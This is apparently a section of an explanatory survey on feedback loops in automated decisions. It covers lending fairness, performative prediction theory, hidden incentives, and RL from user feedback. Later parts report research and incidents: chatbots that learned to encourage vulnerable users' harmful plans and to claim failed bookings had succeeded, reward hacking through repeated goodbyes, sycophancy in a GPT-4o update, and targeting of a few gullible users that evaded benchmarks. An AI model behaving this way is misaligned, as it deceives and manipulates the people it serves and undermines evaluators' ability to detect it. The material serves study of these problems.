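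Liu and colleagues used real credit scores, but they assumed the gains of 75 points and losses of 150 points and did not follow actual borrowers. They also modelled only one round of lending, partly because the wider economy might matter more over longer periods. *FairSense* (2025) describes loan software that meets demographic parity when it goes into use but becomes unfair as credit scores shift. Developers of such a system can set the approval threshold, but they can't control how scores respond to a default.

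Fairness rules do not always backfire. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extended the lending model and found cases in which a fairer policy also benefits the lender. Some applicants just below the lender's break-even point repay their first loan and return as better customers. In one simulation, a lender that considered only immediate losses set a threshold of about 655 for Black applicants. Once borrowers returned, every threshold from 655 down to about 580 was a poor choice, because a lower one would have reduced the lender's losses or the group's rejection rate without worsening the other. This policy aimed to reduce rejections in the worse-off group. When the aim was instead to equalise rejection rates, the lender also rejected more white applicants, and its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

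Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's accuracy can improve because its loans harmed borrowers. They considered an extreme case in which scores never rise and drop by 150 points after a default. Approving more Black applicants who were likely to default lowered those applicants' scores. The lender's later decisions then became more accurate because it could correctly reject people whom its own loans had made less creditworthy, so someone who looked only at the error rate would have seen an improvement.

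### Five places for a loop to enter

A decision can affect later decisions in several ways. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops in them by what the decision changes. They also linked each loop to a type of bias.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be judged | People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it | Representation: the data do not reflect the population |
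| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | Historical: accurate data reflect earlier unfair treatment |
| Feature | The measurements that the model receives | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement: the data misstate what they stand for |
| Model | The data for training or testing the model | An employer learns only about the people it hired | Representation |
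| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a risky borrower more likely to default | Measurement |

Predictive policing in the urn model is a model loop, since patrols determine which crimes enter the data. Pagan and colleagues classify the lending model from Liu and colleagues as a feature loop because the loan changes the borrower's credit score. If a default also damages the borrower's finances and therefore their ability to repay, there is an individual loop as well. Judging the harm requires distinguishing the two, because a lower score could mean that the borrower is worse off or only that their credit record looks worse. Lending can involve all five loops at once.

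Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately in a recommender with 1,000 users and one item to recommend. In the sampling loop, users left if they did not receive the recommendation, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the outcome loop, users were more likely to click if they received the recommendation and less likely if they did not. The model started without bias, but after retraining it misjudged users' real interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test against recorded clicks would have missed this error because the model had learned to predict those clicks.

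The feature loop had the opposite effect. The recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but each recommendation provided new data on what those users clicked, and the bias eventually disappeared. Without that data, the recommender would have kept underestimating their interest. The model loop also reduced errors in the end, but much more slowly for the group that was less interested. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. Their examples show what is possible rather than what is common, because each simulation assumes the loop it illustrates, but they are still a good reason not to treat every loop as a fault.

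### What single-step tests still do well

Many errors matter even if they have no later effects. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person loses something even if the decision never affects another applicant. Single-step tests can find such errors before a system goes into use, and cost far less than following a population for years.

Error checks can also catch the start of a feedback loop. Developers who test a voice assistant on speakers with different accents can see that it works badly for some of them. If they wait until those speakers have stopped using it, the data will come only from the remaining users and will look reassuring. In lending, measurement errors help determine whether a loop improves or worsens a group's position. Liu and colleagues found that if a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and a rule requiring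 equal lending rates is more likely to help the group.

For these purposes, the system must be tested on data that its own decisions have not filtered. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland from public health data, which did not depend on where the police had patrolled. Random decisions can also produce suitable data, as with the officer who visits a random district each day. Choosing patrols at random for a while may be acceptable, but Valdrighi and colleagues point out that deciding bail by coin flip is ethically problematic.

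## Does retraining on new data correct for the model's own influence?

Each retrained model learns from data that its predecessor influenced. Retraining can still make the predictions match what people do, and a theorem describes when it will. But the influence remains, and it becomes harder to see once the predictions match.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that no one could ever forecast the economy from economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their actions would change the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*).

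Researchers now call such predictions *performative*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it performs the act. Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling. If a platform displays a video prominently because its model predicts a visitor will like it, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Others are self-negating, such as a forecast of light traffic that attracts drivers to the road.

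Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, who was interested in election forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction ŷ between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and the outcome is then R(ŷ). The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If the curve R has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal, somewhere between the left and right edges. Publishing a forecast therefore need not make it wrong. But the argument doesn't show how to find the right forecast in practice, and the outcome that forecast leads to may be one that nobody wants.

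### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, carried the idea over to machine learning. They describe a model by its parameters, θ, and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when that model is in use. D is the *distribution map*. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The map's *sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model does:

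W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. An ε of zero means the model has no influence.

Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that θ_S produces:

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ

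A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it produces itself:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same formula can describe a bank with two types of borrower, X = +1 and X = −1. The bank's model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability 1/2 + tX, where t measures how sharply the model separates the types. The true probability is 1/2 + (0.1 + 0.25t)X. If t is 0, the bank treats everyone alike, and the two types repay 60% and 40% of the time. If t is 0.2, the model predicts 70% and 30%, and the two types repay 65% and 35% of the time, perhaps because the bank charges the first type less interest and the second type more.

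Suppose the bank starts with t = 0, waits for the results, and chooses the t with the lowest squared error on them. It then repeats the process with each new model.

| t in use | Predicted repayment, type +1 | Actual repayment, type +1 | t after retraining | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.2350 |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.131 | 0.2328 |
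| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.133 | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.2300 |

Retraining settles at 0.133, where the predicted probabilities are exactly right, but the error is lowest at 0.2, where they are off by five percentage points. Squared error comes partly from the gap between the predicted and true probabilities and partly from chance, since even a perfect forecaster can't know which individuals will repay. The exaggerated model at 0.2 adds 0.0025 to the error through that gap. But it also pushes repayment rates further from 50%, which makes borrowers easier to predict and reduces the error from chance by more than 0.0025. If the bank started at 0.2 and retrained, it would move to 0.15, then 0.1375, and eventually settle at 0.133.

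### When retraining settles

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which this always happens. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ (*strong convexity*), so that one model is clearly best for any given data. A change in a data point must change the slope of the loss by at most β times as much (*smoothness*). If the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and after k rounds

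‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖

The reason is a short chain of inequalities:

1. Two models that are a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most εd.
2. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd.
3. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, the best model for one set of data is at most βεd/γ from the best model for the other.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so all starting models approach the same point. In the lending example, each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance, and four rounds remove more than 99% of it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the influence approaches the threshold. If the factor were 0.95 instead of 0.25, removing 99% of the distance could take 90 rounds.

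A bank sees only a sample of borrowers, not the whole distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining still converges under the same limit on ε, with some further assumptions, even if developers update the model after every observation. Developers can instead collect more data between releases, which means fewer releases but more data overall. Immediate updates work well when the model's influence is weak, but waiting tends to converge faster when that influence is strong.

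If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Many institutions break the condition on sensitivity by acting on a threshold. A school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change how the school treats a pupil. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes a case with no stable model, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A crude navigation app could do the same. If it predicts that a side road is empty, it sends everyone there and the road fills up. After retraining, it predicts a full road and sends nobody, so the road empties.

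However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining's failure beyond the threshold doesn't prove that stable models are hard to find by other methods. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are achievable even when a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump, if the predictor may randomise. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it will be right on average, because the two errors cancel. His general method learns such a random mixture from data, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The method assumes that predictions affect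 only the outcome, not the characteristics on which the model bases them.

This is a much more complete answer to Morgenstern than the one from 1954, but developers will find the original theorem harder to use. They rarely know the distribution map, so they can't check whether ε is small enough without changing the model and watching what people do. The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which isn't true of large neural networks. Later work has relaxed that condition by measuring sensitivity through the model's predictions.

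Researchers have also applied the theory to generative models, whose output can end up in their successors' training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining on a mix of original and generated data converges if the generated share is small enough. If that share is too large, a model may lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect called model collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects both results to performative stability.

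### Learning and steering

Once predictions have effects, a company can lower its error in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ now in use:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and lowering it is called *learning*. The term in brackets is the change in loss once people respond to the new model, and lowering it is called *steering*. Suppose the bank moves from the stable model, t = 0.133, to the optimal one, t = 0.2. The error on its existing borrowers first rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367. Repayment rates then move apart, which lowers the error by 0.0067, to 0.2300.

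Retraining lowers only the first term, so it would never lead the bank to this gain. An A/B test can, because it measures each version after people have responded to it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) counts A/B testing as a way of optimising a model together with its effects. Engineers who keep whichever version scores better ("human-driven RL") can therefore steer users without anyone intending it. The paper suggests that a video platform could reward creators for consistency, which would make their videos' popularity easier to predict.

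Retraining is not designed to steer people, which is a point in its favour, but the stable model still influences them. If the bank treated everyone alike, repayment rates would differ by 20 percentage points between the two types of borrower. Under the stable model they differ by 26.7 points, so the model causes a quarter of the gap. The bank's data does not reveal this. The model predicts repayment rates of 63.3% and 36.7%, borrowers repay at those rates, and refitting the model gives the same result, so the whole gap looks like a fixed difference between the two types of borrower.

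Developers can easily certify that a model is stable by collecting data under it and checking that no other model fits those data better. Establishing that it is optimal is much harder, because those data do not show how people would behave under another model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement.

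The lending example is a mild case, since the stable model's error is within 1% of the lowest possible. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but Miller and colleagues found that this guarantee is often too loose to be informative. In a problem they constructed, retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, but if ε is more than half that value, it converges to the worst available model. Perdomo's forecaster, who picks between 0.5 and slightly more, also has a much larger error than necessary. The forecasts are right on average, but their squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

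An experiment could reveal the bank's influence. If each borrower's own prediction affects whether they repay, the bank could randomly assign a prediction of 60% to some type +1 borrowers and 70% to others. The first group would repay 62.5% of the time and the second 65%, though the groups differed only in their predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that a company has to record its predictions for this kind of analysis. Randomising the predictions helps because, under a fixed rule, people with the same characteristics always get the same prediction, so the data may not show whether the characteristics or the prediction affected the outcome.

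A trial on a small group can be falsely reassuring. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a routing app that its developers test and retrain on selected drivers in San Francisco before they release it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group behaves as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the resulting error can be. These limits depend partly on the share of the test group that changes its behaviour, which the developers can observe.

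Rodemann and colleagues applied these limits to German employment records from 1975 to 2017. They imagined a job centre that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people it trains, the weaker the guarantee that its model will work for other job seekers. This is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. The result concerns a mathematical guarantee, and actual errors could be much smaller than the guarantee allows. They also found that retraining on a sample that has already responded to the model can sometimes improve the guarantee.

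### How much can a platform steer?

Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change its users' behaviour *performative power*. To define it, they take a set of actions F that the firm could choose, such as new ranking rules. For each user u, z(u) stands for the user's present data and z_f(u) for what the data would be if the firm took action f:

P = the largest value, over all f in F, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

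Here dist is the investigator's chosen measure of change, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and E is the expected value. Any single experiment gives a lower bound on P, because the firm might have had a more effective action available. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can't reduce a firm's loss by more than a constant times P, so a firm with no performative power can reduce its loss only by learning.

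In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most performative power, and being able to personalise decisions increases that power. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because users lose nothing by switching. Few real platforms have a perfect substitute, so their power has to be measured.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured it for online search. Their browser extension, Powermeter, rearranged the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each new search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google.

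The top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, and when it moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. The effect was stronger when combined with advertisements and shopping boxes. On searches where Google showed such boxes, the top result received 66% fewer clicks in second place with boxes and advertisements on the page than in first place without them. But these searches made up only 3.2% of the total. The effect of position was larger on Bing, but that estimate is much less certain because few participants used Bing.

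In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked pages by clicks could have started with any of these rankings, and the resulting clicks would have supported keeping it. Relevance still mattered, because Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed first.

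The research grew out of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a rough calculation of how much of a rival shopping site's search traffic Google can influence. If 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places, and the site would lose about 53% of those top-two visits if demoted, the result is roughly 30%. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

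Earlier studies had estimated the effect of position for search advertisements and on the travel site Expedia, and Hardt and colleagues propose using such results as further lower bounds. Powermeter's advantage is that outsiders ran the experiment without Google's cooperation. Its participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The researchers also assumed that a changed results page does not affect the same person's later searches. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence for the first of the three links, that the output changes something, but no evidence about whether the change lasts.

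### No memory and no measure of welfare

The basic theory has the same gap. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, its distribution map has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first. If the bank in the example withdrew its model after ten years, the two types of borrower in the theory would immediately go back to repaying 60% and 40% of the time, whereas real borrowers who had defaulted would still have damaged credit records. Strictly speaking, the basic theory can't represent a reinforcement effect, because it doesn't allow a change to outlive the model that caused it.

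Brown and colleagues extended the theory so that the new distribution depends on the old one as well as on the model: dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁, θₜ), where Tr is a rule for how the population changes. They proved that retraining still converges under a stricter sensitivity condition, and Rodemann and colleagues build on their version. The theory doesn't cover some kinds of influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people creates and changes the categories themselves.

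Calling the model with the lowest error "optimal" is also misleading. As in the extreme case Valdrighi and colleagues considered, accuracy can improve because borrowers do worse. When the bank switches from treating everyone alike to this model, the second type of borrower's repayment rate falls from 40% to 35%.

When a prediction is self-negating, pursuing accuracy can work against the system's purpose. Suppose the two types are pupils who would graduate 60% and 40% of the time, and a school moves resources towards those with low predictions. The effect in the formula then changes from 0.25 to −0.25. Retraining now settles at t = 0.08, and the weaker group's graduation rate rises to 42%. The lowest error is at t = 0.067, where the predictions understate the difference between the groups, so the school moves fewer resources and the rate is only 41.7%. The 0.3-point reduction is small, but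 it arises because helping pupils makes their results harder to predict. A school could avoid this by choosing a loss function that rewards graduation itself, and steering would then mean helping more pupils to graduate.

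## What difference does training with reinforcement learning make?

A recommender shows viewers whichever video they seem most likely to watch now, and watching it can change their tastes as a side effect. The change can also improve the recommender's results if viewers with the new tastes watch more or are easier to predict. In the lending example, moving borrowers' repayment rates further apart would have lowered the bank's error, but retraining never selected a model for that effect. An RL system whose horizon covered the borrowers' response could learn to move the rates apart, because the lower error would count as reward.

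*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system will exploit auto-induced distributional shift, a change in its inputs that the system itself causes. A collision alarm causes such a shift when drivers hear it and brake, and nobody would want to prevent that. The shift is a problem when it raises the system's score in a way the designers did not intend. For instance, a news service may become more accurate at predicting its readers only because the readers it predicted badly have left.

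### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learning system if the system would, with enough capacity and training, come to show that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

For the news service, there is an incentive to drive readers away whenever some types of reader are easier to predict than others. A training method that scores each prediction separately hides this incentive, because the score does not account for changes in the audience. A procedure that compares whole models after their audiences have changed can reveal it. Even then, perhaps no model will act on the incentive, because it could be too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

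Developers may therefore depend on a hidden incentive without knowing it. If they later change the training procedure but keep the same data and measure of success, the system may behave quite differently.

### A test with two numbers

To show this, Krueger and colleagues built a very simple prediction problem. At each step, a model guesses two random numbers, A and B, which both average 0. It has no other information, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the model's guess for B is above 0.5, the next A will be exactly 0, which makes it perfectly predictable.

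Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A model that always guesses 0 has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it instead always guesses just over 0.5 for B, its error on B rises to about 1.25, but its error on A falls to 0. The total drops from 2 to about 1.25, so there is an incentive to make the worse guess for B.

Ordinary supervised training almost never produced this trick. It corrects the guess for B using only the error on B, which pulls the guess back towards 0. The benefit appears one step later, in the error on A, and the calculation doesn't trace it back to the guess for B.

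The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a procedure that selects among models while they continue to learn. They used population-based training, which runs many models side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the models now often guessed above 0.5 for B. If chance pushes one model's guess above 0.5, its error falls at the next step, and the selection procedure copies it. Each model still learns by supervised learning, and none calculates the future benefit. Guessing above 0.5 spread more often when the population was larger and selection was more frequent.

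A companion test used RL with the discount factor set to 0, so only the present reward counted. At each step, the system chose whether to cooperate, which lost it half a point immediately and gained it a whole point at the next step. A system trained only on present reward should not cooperate, and the standard algorithm didn't when it ran without an outer loop. When population-based training was added as the outer loop, the systems often cooperated.

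Another RL algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any outer loop in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward for having cooperated one step earlier, and it credited that reward to the current action. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point. Still, it shows that giving a system a one-step horizon doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later effects.

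### The same selection in a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic. Readers also came back more often if the top article suited them and less often if it did not. Twenty recommenders were trained to predict clicks using supervised learning. They either trained separately or went through a selection every ten steps, in which the most accurate ones were copied.

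With selection, the recommenders' accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and those interests ended up further from where they started. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. Selected recommenders changed their readers more than others of equal accuracy did, but only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, they changed their readers less. A system may have to predict people fairly well before it can gain from changing them.

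Readers in this simulation changed even without selection, because its designers assumed that they would. Selection could make the change larger, but only when the reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

The A/B tests of "human-driven RL" are also an outer loop. Each version of a product usually keeps its own group of users for the length of the test, so its score on the tenth day includes whatever it did to them on the first nine. If one version makes people more interested in the videos it is good at finding, that counts in its favour, just as the easier A counted in favour of the odd guess for B. (Moving users from one version to another would weaken this link, which is the idea behind a remedy that Krueger and colleagues call context swapping.)

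A/B testing only partly resembles population-based training. Population-based training led models to follow the incentive most often when populations were large and selection was frequent, whereas a company may compare a handful of versions every few weeks. A ten-day test also can't reward a change that takes three months. But engineers propose versions they expect to do well rather than adjusting models at random, and they can choose a measure such as whether people return the next day, which extends the effective horizon beyond any single output. A/B tests are probably weak at discovering how to change people but effective at keeping versions that already do.

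### Recommenders that gain from new tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short horizon with a long one more directly. In its simulation, each user's preference and each item of content is a direction on a circle. Engagement is high when the two directions match and negative when they are opposed. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy, an assumption taken from a theory in economics. All users start with preferences near 130°. Users whose preferences are around 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

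One recommender was trained to maximise engagement at the present step and another to maximise it over the long run. Both used the same RL algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of the time horizon. The long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences strongly towards one spot on the circle. The one-step recommender had the same kind of effect, but much weaker. With random recommendations, preferences stayed spread out and drifted the opposite way.

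Carroll and colleagues then scored the items that users had chosen against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The preferences the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

A company can observe only something like the first row, where the long-horizon recommender looks 31% better. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations have no value. The one-step recommender has no incentive to change users, yet it also loses about two thirds of its score when judged by their original preferences.

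Neither alternative standard is obviously right, because people's tastes can also change for the better. Carroll and colleagues offer both only as ways to flag changes that deserve a closer look. They chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive, and they warn that it may not do so in real settings. The simulation shows that the incentive can be strong and that a penalty can weaken its effect, but it doesn't measure how strong the incentive is on any actual platform.

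### Training language models on their users' approval

The same question arose for chatbots trained with RL from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual procedure, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer. RL then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the origins of this procedure and warns that complicated feedback could arise once companies tune models on users' experiences, with desired abilities coming and going from one round of training to the next.

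Unlike most paid raters, users rate answers to their own questions, so the conversation contains clues about what the person rating would like to hear. Interconnects argued in 2025 that sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views whether or not they deserve it, probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation as positive or negative. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

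Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot's tool for booking trips failed, which the user couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot began to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

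In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. For the therapist chatbot, the researchers then cut the share of users who could be manipulated in this way to 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users' harmful plans, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It told the two groups apart by the background information in the conversation, which portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the background information made these traits less obvious.

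Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, with even the most harmful models scoring about the same as the original. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. A benchmark that averages over many ordinary prompts is unlikely to include the few that trigger the behaviour.

This is good evidence that RL can find and exploit people's weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it learns to change people. In the conversations with the therapist, the chatbot replied only once, to a user who already wanted to do the harmful thing, and was rated highly for approving. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it and enjoyed it rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. This is closer to learning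 to change people, because the reward came from changing what they did, although Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

A horizon of one or two steps was enough to produce all of these results. The researchers saw no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps, but their training became unstable, so this is weak evidence about what better long-horizon methods would do. No real people took part in the experiments. The reason to take the 2% result seriously is that it requires only a small minority of real users to rate answers as the simulated ones did.

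### A live test with heart reactions

About six months later, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta published an experiment on actual users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). People can attach a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, and about one reply in a thousand received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained two versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared these with a version that gave hearts no weight, using at least a million prompts for each.

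| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

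Goodbyes increased because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, and it also shows that the reward had a short time horizon, since each reply was scored separately. A reward for keeping people talking for weeks would be unlikely to encourage the system to end conversations early.

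Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly as a short-term signal of long-term use, since new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that A/B tests later found. A company could therefore use the model to screen many candidates before testing any on users. The experiment did not test whether the cheerful versions affected users beyond the moment they reacted.

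### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

ChatGPT's training ended with RL on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and included newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to too much focus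 on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The update did well on automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users liked the model in a small A/B test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

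Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, give more detail on how the company chose a version of the update. Engineers had made many versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but the company chose it based on the measurements.

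There were two loops. RL made the model more likely to give the kind of answers users had rated well, and the company then favoured the version that brought people back. RL produced a version flattering enough to cause a scandal, but the company's choice alone might have led to a milder form of the same result, because a company can prefer the more flattering of several versions however it trained them.

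OpenAI began reversing the update late on Sunday by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also among those that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The rollback removed only the latest changes, and OpenAI kept the earlier ones because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

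In August, OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, though it still looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. GPT-5, which came out that month, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users protested again. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day.

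These protests could show a complete loop, in which months with a flattering chatbot gave people a taste for flattery, and that taste then influenced the company's next product. The protesters could equally be people who already wanted such a companion and stayed with the model that suited them. Ratings and return visits would rise in either case, as with watch-time on Kuaishou.

### How much depends on the reward

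Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, like ChatGPT's users, prefer agreeable answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. An automatic classifier flagged conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The flagged conversations had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

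Users gave ratings well below average when the conversation showed that they had acted on the chatbot's judgement or advice against their own values, often with regret. But when users had adopted false beliefs, their ratings were still above average, presumably because they had not noticed the beliefs were false. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

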